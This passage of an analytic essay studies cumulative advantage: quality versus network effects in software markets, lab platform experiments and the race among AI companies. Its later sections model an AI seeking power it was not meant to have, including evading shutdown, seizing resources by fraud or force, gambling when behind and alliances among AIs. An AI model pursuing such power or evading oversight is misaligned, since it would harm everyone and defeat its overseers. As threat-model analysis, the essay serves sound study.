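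In spreadsheets, a late entrant overtook the leader. Lotus had led the market in share and quality since 1983. Microsoft launched Excel for the PC in 1987, and reviewers initially rated it lower than Lotus. Excel passed Lotus in quality in 1989 and in market share in 1993. Microsoft's name and distribution may have helped, but they weren't enough alone. Microsoft's personal finance program, Money, had consistently lower ratings than Quicken and never overtook it in the years studied.

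The 88% figure makes quality look more decisive than it was, because it covers only brands that overtook a larger one. In another ten cases, a smaller brand became better than a larger one but didn't overtake it before the data ended, often because its quality advantage was brief. With these cases included, better challengers went on to overtake the larger brand about three-quarters of the time.

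Tellis and colleagues found that quality ratings predicted the next year's market share, but market share didn't predict the next year's ratings. This makes it less likely that reviewers favoured products because they were popular, although the test could miss reviewers who responded to popularity within the same year.

The quality differences were often large. In a typical market, ratings ranged from 10 down to 4, and each point of advantage raised a smaller brand's odds of overtaking in a given year by 37%. The study is therefore much better evidence about clearly superior products than about those with a modest edge. Buyers also replaced their software about every three years, which gave challengers frequent chances.

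Ratchford (2009) points out in a published reply, *Quality May Not Win*, that the sample includes only products that companies chose to launch. A company with a better product may never have entered the market if it thought the incumbent's network was unbeatable. Suppliers can also weaken network effects by making a new product compatible with the old one, as Microsoft did when it made Excel compatible with Lotus.

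Ratchford's main counterexample is the operating system. Microsoft's DOS and its successor, Windows, had dominated for more than 25 years without being demonstrably better than alternatives such as Macintosh and Linux. He thinks the large number of programs that ran on Windows probably helped. Tellis and colleagues instead count the move from DOS to Windows as a change of leader. They also treat PCs and Macs as separate markets, which leaves out the competition between them, where network effects may have mattered most.

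In *Why Quality May Not Always Win*, Gretz and Basuroy (2013) found that the effects of quality and network size in the US video game industry from 1995 to 2007 varied over the life cycle of a product generation.

### Why single histories don't settle it

Google entered web search after Yahoo and AltaVista and overtook both, which looks like a victory for the better product. But the Santa Fe Institute's *Increasing Returns* uses Google as an example of a company that got ahead "by chance or clever strategy" and could then lock in the market. Both accounts could be partly right, since better search results may have won Google its early users and feedback may have multiplied them.

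Even if we knew which product was better, we could learn little from one contest about how reliably the better product wins. In the first example of Arthur's model, the better technology wins 75% of the time. If it always won, a single win for it would be only a third more likely, so seeing one barely helps us tell the two cases apart. The lasting dominance of Windows is just as hard to interpret, because nobody can rerun the 1980s to see how often another system would have won.

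### Platform choice in the laboratory

Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan made such reruns possible by creating small laboratory markets. In their 2009 experiment, 80 people played in groups of four and chose between two platforms over 15 rounds (HKUST, 2010). Only one platform, usually the worse one, was available for the first five rounds. Each group had two types of player, like buyers and sellers, with two players of each type. Players earned more when the opposite type joined them on a platform and less when their own type did.

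In the version of the game with the smallest quality gap, each player earned 9 points per round after fees if everyone used the better platform and 8 if everyone used the worse one. A player who switched to the better platform while everyone else stayed on the worse one earned only 1, so a group could easily have stayed on the worse platform. Yet the better platform reached 90% of the market within four rounds of its launch. Players never got stuck on the worse platform in 60 contests, according to the summary quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009).

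But switching was much easier than in most real markets. Players had no skills to relearn and could change their minds in the next round. Two players of opposite types could move together and still earn 8 points each, so a group needed very little coordination to start switching. Bozzo (2009) objected that the payoffs left out some important kinds of feedback, such as a technology improving as people learn to use it, and that payoffs like Arthur's could easily produce lock-in.

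In *Platform Selection in the Lab*, Heggedal and Helland (2014) tested the result's robustness with 108 students. They replicated it with the original payoffs, then raised a single payoff by 11 points. It went to a player who was on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type but without the other player of their own type, like a seller with two customers and no competitor. Nobody gets this payoff when everyone uses the same platform, so in standard theory raising it shouldn't have stopped groups from settling on the better one.

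Each student played three contests, in a newly drawn group each time. In the third, the better platform's average share was 97% with the original payoffs but 36% with the bonus. The bonus also made a head start matter. With the bonus and otherwise identical payoffs, the better platform's share averaged 51% if it had been available first and 24% if the worse one had. But most groups playing with the bonus never settled on either platform, and players switched in 27% of rounds, compared with 4% under the original payoffs.

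## Competition among AI companies and models

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 and, four months later, GPT-4, which no rival matched for about a year. OpenAI's main competitors have been Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google, which makes Gemini. A lead in AI could grow through three feedback loops. A company with more revenue can buy more computing power to train its next models, one with more users can collect more data, and one with better models can use them to speed up its research.

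### How strong the loops are

Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Its spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so OpenAI's head start hasn't made its spending grow faster than Anthropic's. Under linear feedback, the fitness ratio is the ratio of two competitors' continuous growth rates. For these companies it is $\ln 4/\ln 3$, or about 1.26. At these rates, the faster-growing company would catch a rival with twice its budget in about two and a half years. But investors also pay for computing, so the fitness ratio may partly reflect their expectations rather than customers' preferences.

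Higher revenue doesn't seem to give AI companies a very long lead. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, which works out to about a thirtieth as much per firm. Yet Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities. The revenue comparison probably exaggerates the difference in resources, because some Chinese firms, such as Alibaba, can fund AI with income from their other businesses.

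Google can also fund its AI with advertising revenue. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent $7.7 billion on shared AI research in the third quarter of 2026 but published no revenue figure for the Gemini app, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*. The advertising revenue resembles the wages in Franchini's urn model, which can prevent a monopoly because they don't depend on a competitor's size.

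There is little public evidence on how much users' data helps. Models don't seem to learn much simply from repeating a task. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a test in which models showed little sign of learning as they repeatedly played a complex board game. A company therefore has to turn its users' data into training material to benefit from it. Having the most users doesn't guarantee having the best model. ChatGPT still received half of Americans' chatbot prompts in June 2026, when Anthropic took the capability record from OpenAI.

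The third loop is growing fastest. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices outside customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month. Anthropic says that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's new code (Linford, 2026, *AI copyright shifts to live answers as Brazil halts Meta*).

These figures measure how much the companies use their models, not how much the models speed up their research. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a trial of six models on 11 tasks from Epoch's own work. The best did well at coding and data analysis but fell short at designing informative experiments and interpreting results. Research may therefore speed up much less than coding. If every leading company uses its models this way, the whole field could speed up without anyone's lead growing.

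### Who has held first place

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The table shows which company held the record from GPT-4's release until June 2026, based on Epoch AI's scores and release dates.

| Company | Took the record | Days held | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
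| OpenAI | March 2023 | 352 | 126 |
| Anthropic | February 2024 | 40 | 127 |
| OpenAI | April 2024 | 72 | 129 |
| Anthropic | June 2024 | 84 | 130 |
| OpenAI | September 2024 | 200 | 143 |
| Google | March 2025 | 16 | 145 |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | 216 | 150 |
| Google | November 2025 | 23 | 153 |
| OpenAI | December 2025 | 180 | 162 |

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 then took the record on 9 June 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead had passed from one model to another 17 times since February 2024, with models holding it for a median of about seven weeks. OpenAI's position was more secure than these figures suggest. In eight of the 17 cases, OpenAI was replacing its own model. It led on 1,020 of the 1,183 days in the table, and the first four times it lost the record, it regained it within 12 weeks.

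The contest was closer later in 2026. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took the record in September, but by late October it shared first place with Claude Opus 5.5 at 169, and Mantell and Stewart put Google's Gemini 4 Argon only three points behind. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra was roughly level with it about a week later. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) names both as the top models on the index. By the time the record reached 174, it had passed from one company to another 12 times, according to Globaia, which charts Epoch's data.

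Most of these leads were too small to be certain. The median new record up to June 2026 was about two points above the old one, while the 90% interval for a single model typically extends two or three points either way. Epoch also revises its scores. It later raised GPT-6 Astra's score to 169 from the initial 166 reported in Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

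The models' ranking also depends on the test. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra scored two points above Claude Fable 5.1 overall but three points below it in software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) put it five points below Fable 5.1 on a rival index. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first on 206 professional tasks in November. But Hong found that it scored 17 points below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's own work tasks, although the two nearly tied on the index. Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

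Even a fairly large lead could disappear quickly. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, it scored nearly six points more than any other company's model on the index, or five months of progress at the average rate. Claude Fable 5 passed it 47 days later. But OpenAI's real lead may have been smaller, because Anthropic already had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it hadn't released to the public. Mythos Preview scored 165 on Epoch's separate cybersecurity index, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5.

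The record score on the index rose roughly in a straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, at 14 points a year. If the third loop were already strong, we might expect the rise to have accelerated. Fable 5.2 may be the first sign of acceleration. Epoch AI's trend implied a score of about 168 for its release date, and it scored 174, at the very top of the 90% prediction range. But one model isn't much evidence, and equal gains on the index don't necessarily represent equal amounts of research.

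### What eighteen records can show

By June 2026, OpenAI had set 13 of the 18 records, Anthropic three and Google two. If each record had gone to one of the three companies at random, the chance of any company getting 13 or more would be about one in 400. If the companies were equally good but their records followed a Pólya urn that started with one ball for each company, the chance would be one in three. OpenAI's dominance is therefore good evidence against equally good companies with no feedback, but it could easily have come from early luck that feedback amplified, or from OpenAI being better.

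The order of the 18 records shows no sign of short-term momentum. If holding the record made a company more likely to set the next one, companies would break their own records more often than in a random order. They did so eight times, while shuffling the records would produce about nine such cases on average. Some momentum could be hidden, because companies that have just released their best model rarely have a better one ready. The result also doesn't rule out lasting cumulative advantage, because the Pólya urn, like shuffling, makes every order equally likely.

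These records are too few to estimate a modest edge. If each record were one unit in a two-company urn, 18 records would leave the fitness ratio uncertain by a factor of at least 1.6 in either direction. Detecting a 10% edge would require about 1,800 records. At the rate up to June 2026, about one every ten weeks, reaching that number would take 340 years, and the companies' relative fitness would surely change in that time.

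### Users who can leave

ChatGPT's early lead in users has shrunk quickly. Rijo cites estimates by the measurement company Comscore that ChatGPT's share of US prompts to seven assistants fell from 70% in January 2026 to 50% in June, while Gemini's rose from 17% to 30%. Comscore gave no margins of error. Worldwide, the Gemini app grew from 650 million monthly users to over a billion in the year to October.

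A better product doesn't seem to explain Gemini's growth. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*, the app passed a billion users in August, while Google's new flagship model was late and rivals had released several models considered more powerful. The article describes Google's existing audience as the company's main asset. Gemini was Google's 14th product to reach a billion users. ChatGPT's early lead as the first popular chatbot was therefore competing with an advantage Google had already built in other markets.

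Users can also leave a chatbot, unlike units in the urn, which never change owners. *The Economics of Builder Saturation in Digital Markets* (Catovic, 2026) includes such switching in a model of markets for AI-built software. In each period, a fraction $\delta$ of users' attention becomes available again, and products compete for it according to size and quality, much as in the urn formula.

With linear feedback, this rule makes it far easier for the better of two chatbots to overcome its rival's head start. Suppose the better chatbot has a 10% edge but only a tenth of its rival's users. If people reconsider a tenth of all use each month, it catches up in about 20 years. If they reconsider half, it catches up in about four. In the ordinary urn, it would catch up only after the rival had grown ten-billion-fold. Under superlinear feedback, however, easy switching doesn't help a chatbot below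 the tipping point, because people who reconsider mostly choose the larger one.

Gemini gained on ChatGPT even faster than in these examples. ChatGPT had 4.1 times as many US prompts as Gemini in January but only 1.7 times as many in June. Even if all users had chosen afresh every month, Gemini would have needed an edge of about 20% to gain that much under linear feedback. This edge includes whatever Google gained by promoting Gemini in its other products. Feedback may instead be sublinear, in which case a smaller edge would have been enough.

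Individual models lose their appeal quickly too. According to Aigazine, an analysis by LMArena, a site that ranks models by users' votes, found that a top model now stays in first place for about 35 days on average and drops out of the top ten in about seven months. This turnover removes most of a model's head start, as ageing does for papers, but the company that made the model keeps its money, staff and customers.

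### Copying and the cost of entry

New methods spread quickly between companies. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1-mini, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It beat the previous record by 6.6 points. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model, R1, that scored three points higher than o1-mini but three points lower than OpenAI's newer o1.

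Rivals can also copy through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months in early 2026, compared with three months in an October 2025 estimate. We would expect a short lag if copying works well, but developers of open models also do original research, so we can't tell from the lag alone how much they copy. Copying can't easily put a follower ahead, since it works only while there is a better model to learn from.

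Staff take knowledge with them when they move between companies. In April 2025, Meta's best model was 14 points behind the record, about a year's progress. Meta then set up a new AI laboratory and hired researchers from its rivals. The laboratory's first major model, in April 2026, was six points behind the record. Thinking Machines, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2025, matched GPT-5's score in July 2026, 11 months after GPT-5 came out. Both companies also had a lot of money, so hiring was only part of the reason for their progress.

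New companies can copy methods or hire teams, but few can spend anything like $10 billion a quarter on computing power. xAI, founded in 2023, came within 0.6 points of the record in July 2025, but only OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have held it since GPT-4's release. Cumulative advantage may therefore do more to keep other companies out of this group than to decide which of the three leads.

### Whether language models favour what is popular

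Another feedback loop could develop if AI systems increasingly choose which products and sources people use. Artificial early popularity strongly swayed Chupilkin's AI agents, though leads that arose naturally mostly faded. Those agents lacked independent tastes because they were all copies of one model, and a market where a few models make most of the choices would be similar.

Models may also favour their own output. Hong found that models preferred it to better human work and tended to reuse existing ideas in research tasks. If a model also preferred its own output to a rival model's, a company whose model made more of the choices would be chosen more often, even if its product were worse. Hong compared model output with human work, so the finding doesn't show whether models are biased against one another.

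## What a modest edge would be worth to an AI seeking power

So far, the competitors in AI have been companies and the models they sell, but an AI system could also compete for itself by trying to gain money, computing power or influence that nobody meant it to have. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead big enough to allow "complete world domination". An AI's chance of getting such a lead depends heavily on whether its rivals are human institutions, which start with nearly all the resources, or other AI systems, which may start at about the same size as it does.

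### Catching up with human institutions

Suppose an AI controls a fraction $f$ of the resources that human institutions control, and its resources grow faster than theirs by $g$ a year (as a continuous rate). It draws level after

$$T = \frac{\ln(1/f)}{g}$$

years. With a thousandth of their resources and a growth advantage of 10 percentage points, this takes 69 years. With an advantage of 100 points, it takes 7.

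| Growth advantage | Years to parity from 1/10 | From 1/1,000 | From 1/1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 154 | 461 | 921 |
| 10 points | 23 | 69 | 138 |
| 100 points | 2.3 | 6.9 | 14 |

The AI's starting size matters much less than its growth advantage. Starting with a millionth of the world's productive physical capital instead of a thousandth only doubles the wait, but cutting the growth advantage to a tenth makes the wait ten times as long. Forethought puts that capital at about $400 trillion, so a thousandth is $400 billion and a millionth is $400 million.

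Ten points a year is much larger than the modest edge used in the urn models. If human institutions grow at 3% a year, an AI growing at 13% has a fitness ratio above 4. With a 10% edge, the AI would grow at 3.3% and take 2,300 years to reach parity. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800, during the Industrial Revolution, and is about 25 times Mali's today. Britain therefore grew only 0.7 points a year faster than Mali, and an advantage of that size would take almost a thousand years to close a thousandfold gap.

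The 1.5-point row roughly matches what some economists expect AI to add to growth. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) includes an estimate that generative AI could raise US productivity growth by just under 1.5 points a year for a decade. But that growth would go to the people and firms using AI, so the estimate doesn't measure an AI's advantage over them.

An AI would also have to go the whole period without being stopped. If people had a 5% chance each year of noticing it and shutting it down, it would reach parity in only 3% of cases with the 10-point advantage, but in 70% with the 100-point one. The chance of being caught would probably rise as the AI grew, since an AI that controls a tenth of the world's resources is hard to overlook.

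The formula also assumes that the AI keeps what it produces, but an AI could do most of the world's work without coming close to controlling most of its resources. Suppose an AI generates all of the economy's growth, but its owners and customers receive nine-tenths of the gains. The AI would never catch up with human institutions, however fast the economy grew, because they would gain nine times as much as it did. To overtake them by growth alone, it would have to keep more than half of the gains.

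An AI might instead take resources by force or fraud. *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses the Battle of Hastings in 1066 as an analogy. A few thousand Norman and allied troops beat an army from a much larger kingdom, then took over its land, courts and church. This shows that a small force with better methods can win without first outgrowing its opponent. The example is weak evidence about how often that happens, because people choose such examples from the invasions that succeeded. Luck also played a part, since the English army had fought another invasion in the north less than three weeks earlier.

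### Copying, speed and self-improvement

Raising and educating a person takes about two decades, but anyone with the files and enough chips can quickly copy a trained AI. The AI workforce can therefore grow as fast as the supply of chips. Forethought argues that once AI can do both mental and physical work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. It guesses that physical capital would at first double about once a year. At that rate, an AI that started with a thousandth of humanity's resources and kept everything it produced would catch up in ten years if human institutions didn't grow.

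The usual argument that a small edge becomes a large one relies more on self-improvement. Bostrom thought the first project to reach superintelligence might be months ahead of the next. *Superintelligence* (2020), an online summary of a chapter from his 2014 book of the same name, explains that this could be enough time to stop every rival and form a "singleton", a single power with no competitors.

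*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, gives figures for this process. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses its models to speed up its own research. Its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI help by early 2026, and three times as fast by January 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander put the multiplier at 10 by mid-2027. In the summary on Astral Codex Ten, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and reaches superintelligence by early 2028.

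These multipliers overstate the overall speed-up, because *AI 2027* attributes only about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If computing power grows at its usual rate, a multiplier of 1.5 makes overall progress 1.25 times as fast, a multiplier of 3 makes it twice as fast, and a multiplier of 10 makes it 5.5 times as fast.

Even so, a short lead can become much more valuable. Suppose a rival follows the same path as the leader, six months behind. While the leader moves at normal speed, the rival lags by six months of progress. If the leader then moves at 5.5 times that speed for six months, the rival will lag by 33 months of normal progress, although it is still six months behind on the calendar.

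This happens only if the leader keeps the speed-up to itself. If both companies can use equally good AI researchers, because the leader sells them or the rival has copied them, the gap stays at six months of normal progress. The rival could then reach the leader's current level in about a month. So the value of a lead depends more on whether everyone's AI research speeds up together than on how fast AI improves.

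Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, had already argued from historical cases that a lead could be decisive even if AI improved gradually. He uses "soft takeoff" to mean roughly an Industrial Revolution that happens 10 to 100 times as fast. Six months at that pace would equal 5 to 50 years of industrial progress, and a country 50 years ahead in weapons has an enormous advantage. He later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* that a key argument in the post was flawed, and offered an improved version.

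Self-improvement could also run into limits. In an example from *AI 2027*, human researchers would exhaust the available improvements in 5 to 10 years, while AI that worked 100 times as fast would do so in 18 to 37 days. The leader would then stop pulling ahead, and its rivals could catch up unless it had already used its lead to stop them.

Some of the same forecasters have since estimated, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that events have moved 70 to 90% as fast as in *AI 2027*. Their model now also accounts for the need to train a new model before a developer can benefit from many software improvements, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. If training takes three months, for example, a company can complete only four rounds of training a year, however quickly its models come up with ideas.

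### The case for slow, shared growth

The economist Robin Hanson disputed the idea of a single runaway AI in a 2008 debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought that an AI improving its own design could leave the rest of the world behind. Hanson expected progress to come from many small improvements, spread across many projects that trade with one another. His essay "Dreams of Autarky" is about how hard it is for any part of a modern economy to do without the rest. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he also expected the first human-level AIs to be uploaded human brains, which now looks unlikely, but his argument about trade doesn't depend on that.

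The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a newer case for gradual progress in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). He argued that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a good one, and that a somewhat worse version of a transformative AI would have nearly as much impact. Weaker systems should therefore change the world before the powerful one arrives. He accepts that nuclear weapons were a big exception.

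He thinks the best counterargument is that humans achieved vastly more than chimpanzees after a fairly small evolutionary change. If the last AI before the powerful one is as useless at science as a chimpanzee, progress will look sudden. He replies that evolution never selected chimpanzees for doing science, whereas companies will deliberately make each AI as useful as they can. He adds that even an AI one step short of the powerful one would almost certainly have a decisive strategic advantage if someone introduced it to the world of 2018, but it won't have one if the rest of the world has nearly equal AI when it arrives.

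Even a "slow" takeoff can be very fast. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one where the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it doubles in a single year. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers what happens if AI can substitute perfectly for people and its output triples every year. If human output stays at 100, total yearly output is about 101, 104, 111, 133, 200 and then 400. If human output also grows a little, the economy doubles over four years just before it doubles in one, so this counts as a slow takeoff. But AI output has grown from about 1% of human output to three times human output in five years.

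In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to take decades to transform society. They distinguish between improving AI methods, building useful products and getting people to adopt them. Electric generators took nearly 40 years to raise productivity much, because factories had to be redesigned first. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, partly because companies couldn't safely expand testing faster. Some knowledge also requires slow experiments on people, such as drug trials, however fast an AI thinks.

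Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that power matters more than intelligence, and that people using AI as a tool can stay in control of it. Before a company trusts an AI with important decisions, the AI has to do well at less important ones, and one that behaves badly loses its chance. In urn-model terms, a misbehaving AI would lose later gains because of its early failures. But this safeguard works only if the AI misbehaves while the stakes are low. They call deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to also help detect it.

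Narayanan and Kapoor's case for human control depends partly on a prediction that AI won't be meaningfully better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. An AI that could talk its overseers into anything would be much harder to control. In some existing tests, AIs tried to persuade people to give a £20 bonus to charity. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people often give to charity anyway, so these tests don't necessarily show whether an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

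Kapoor and Narayanan's 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, notes that the argument from slow adoption has a limit, because an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The paper discusses human attackers, but the same would apply to an AI that stole money or broke into computers. Slow adoption would therefore limit what an AI can earn much more than what it can steal, and defences against theft would matter more. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly.

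### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought examines whether a country that led in AI could outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. With linear feedback and equal fitness it couldn't, but with superlinear feedback its lead would widen. Forethought's illustration is

$$Y(t) = \frac{Y_0}{1 - kY_0t}$$

where $Y_0$ is a country's starting output and $k$ is a constant. This corresponds to a feedback strength of 2. If one country starts 10% smaller than another, then by the time the larger has grown a hundredfold, the smaller has grown only about ninefold and is a twelfth of its size.

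Trade changes the result, because trading partners grow as one economy. A country with 25% of world output would fall behind if the other 75% traded among themselves. It would need more than half of world output, alone or with allies, to outgrow everyone else.

Copying is a bigger obstacle. A follower can adopt inventions that the leader had to make, and Forethought thinks a country would need a large, coordinated effort to prevent this. The United States doesn't seem to be planning one. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) describes a policy of gaining global dominance through technology exports, which would spread much of the technology a country would have to withhold to outgrow the rest of the world.

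AI might also make secrets easier to keep. A reply on LessWrong to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* argues that leaks and spying will fall sharply once AIs have replaced human researchers, since no person will know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

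A single company would have a harder time, because it would need physical capital as well as AI. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquires $1 trillion of capital and has nine months before a rival catches up. To pass the $400 trillion that everyone else owns in that time, it would have to double its capital every month. If its capital doubled every year instead, it would need nearly nine years. Forethought has since said that faster doubling is more plausible than it first thought, but still calls the outcome unlikely. An AI acting alone would face the same problem without a company's legal right to own property.

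### Two AI systems with noisy growth

Rival AI systems could start much closer together. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a scenario where two American companies are only one month behind the leader at the start of 2027. In a contest this close, luck could easily outweigh a modest edge.

Let $L$ be the logarithm of the stronger system's size divided by the weaker one's. Suppose that $L$ rises by $\delta$ a year on average and that luck adds random changes with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ a year. As in Gibrat's model, luck affects each system as a whole, so it doesn't average out as the systems grow. If they start level, the probability that the weaker system is ahead after $t$ years is

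$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\delta\sqrt{t}}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the standard bell curve. Take $\delta = 0.1$, a growth advantage of 10 points a year, and $\sigma = 0.3$, which means that a typical year's luck changes the ratio of their sizes by about a third. The weaker system is then ahead with probability 0.37 after one year and 0.16 after nine. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has measured either number for AI systems seeking power.

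A longer contest favors the stronger system because its advantage grows in proportion to $t$, while the effect of luck grows only in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$. But a contest for power may end early, once either side has a big enough lead to overpower the other. Suppose the contest ends when $L$ reaches $B$ or $-B$, and let $p$ be the stronger system's chance of winning.

To find $p$, consider the quantity $e^{-\theta L}$ with $\theta = 2\delta/\sigma^2$. With this choice of $\theta$, the upward drift and the random changes cancel out, so its expected value always stays at 1, where it starts. Its expected value at the end of the contest must therefore also be 1:

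$$p\,e^{-\theta B} + (1-p)\,e^{\theta B} = 1$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2\delta B/\sigma^2}}$$

The average length of the contest is $B(2p-1)/\delta$, because $L$ ends at $B(2p-1)$ on average and rises by $\delta$ a year.

| Lead that decides the contest | Chance that the stronger system wins | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1-fold | 55% | 5 weeks |
| 1.5-fold | 71% | 1.7 years |
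| 2-fold | 82% | 4.5 years |
| 3-fold | 92% | 9.2 years |
| 10-fold | 99% | 23 years |

The smaller the lead needed to win, the more the outcome depends on chance. If a small lead is enough, the contest usually ends before the stronger system's growth advantage has had much effect.

Nobody knows how large a lead would be decisive. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* predicts that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* treats the claim that any AI could give one superpower such an advantage over the others as a separate premise that needs its own argument. For example, even a tenfold lead might not be enough if the losing side could always retaliate with nuclear weapons, while a small lead might be enough if one side could disable the other's computers in a surprise attack.

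If the weaker system starts twice as large as the stronger one and a threefold lead decides the contest, the stronger system's chance of winning falls from 92% to 60%.

Chance also plays a larger role when there are more competitors, because any of them could get lucky. Suppose one system has a 10-point growth advantage over each of nine equal rivals, and each system's luck is independent. The best system has a 19% chance of leading after one year, compared with 63% against a single rival. After nine years, the chances are 48% and 84%. Even with nine rivals, the best system is more likely to lead than any other system.

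### Allies, gambles and shared designs

The competitors in this model don't react to one another, but real ones could ally against the leader. A system that is 1.5 times as large as each of two rivals has only 43% of the total, so the two together are stronger. It needs to be more than twice as large as each of them to outweigh both, and more than nine times as large as each if there are nine. Alliances therefore increase the lead needed to dominate, which gives skill more time to affect the outcome. But they can be hard to form. The second- to tenth-strongest countries could probably defeat the strongest if they joined forces, yet they rarely try.

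Forethought says allies have reason to be cautious, because if 51 of 100 equal participants outgrew the other 49, then 26 of those 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Participants who foresee this may prefer that nobody outgrows anyone. Forethought thinks a shared ideology or binding commitments could remove the fear of being outgrown later, and AI systems might make such commitments more easily if they can inspect each other's code.

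A system that is behind can also gamble. If risky strategies doubled $\sigma$ to 0.6 without changing average growth, the weaker system's chance of winning a threefold contest would rise from 8% to 35%. It could do better still by gambling only when behind. People could mistake an AI's recklessness for confidence when it may be losing.

Copying narrows the gap between the systems. Suppose whichever system is behind closes about 40% of the gap each year by imitation. The stronger system's lead then settles at an average of about 22%, and the weaker one is ahead a quarter of the time, no matter how long the contest lasts. The stronger system has a threefold lead only about a thousandth of the time.

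A shared design can have the opposite effect if it means the systems also share luck. Two systems built on the same model would benefit from the same discoveries and suffer from the same flaws. If this halved $\sigma$ to 0.15, the stronger system would win a 1.5-fold contest 97% of the time instead of 71%, though a common design would probably shrink its edge as well. If the systems also had the same goals, they might not care which one won, and they could cooperate from the start. Counting them as separate competitors would then make the balance of power look safer than it was.

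A slow takeoff gives people more time to intervene in a contest between AIs, for example by cutting off one side's chips or shutting it down. The Global Priorities Project argues that a slow takeoff also makes a world with many AI systems more likely, which would preserve more of the existing balance of power and make the outcome depend less on any one system behaving well.

### Races that reward cutting corners

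The noisy-growth model doesn't account for how safe the winner is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between development teams in which precautions slow a team down. Each team has a capability $c$, drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a level of safety $s$ between 0 and 1. The team with the highest $c - s$ builds the first powerful AI. It succeeds with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

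Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at $1-e$, where $e$ is the enmity between them. Suppose all capabilities are public and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. To beat it, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below $s - \Delta$, which gives it an expected value of about $s - \Delta$. If it lets the leader win, its expected value is $s(1-e)$. Cutting safety isn't worthwhile if

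$$s - \Delta \leq s(1-e), \qquad \text{or} \qquad s \leq \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

The leader can therefore set its safety level at $\Delta/e$, up to a maximum of 1, without inviting a challenge. At that level, if $\Delta = 0.1$, the leader's project ends in disaster 90% of the time when enmity is at its maximum of 1 and 50% of the time when enmity is 0.2.

The most capable team always wins in this model, but a team with only a modest edge is dangerous because it has to cut corners to stay ahead. With $\mu = 1$ and maximum enmity, the average probability of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Halving the enmity lowers it to 42% for two teams. Armstrong and colleagues also find that the probability for two teams at maximum enmity falls to 50% if no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, because neither team knows that a rival is close behind.

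Frequent public rankings of AI models could therefore make a race more dangerous, although secrecy can also undermine the trust needed to reduce enmity. The exact percentages shouldn't be taken seriously, because the model treats every loss of safety as a gain in speed. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that among self-driving car companies, Waymo was more cautious than Cruise and Uber and outlasted both. Companies in that industry quickly lose their licence or reputation after an accident, whereas the first serious accident with a powerful AI might come too late for such penalties to encourage caution.

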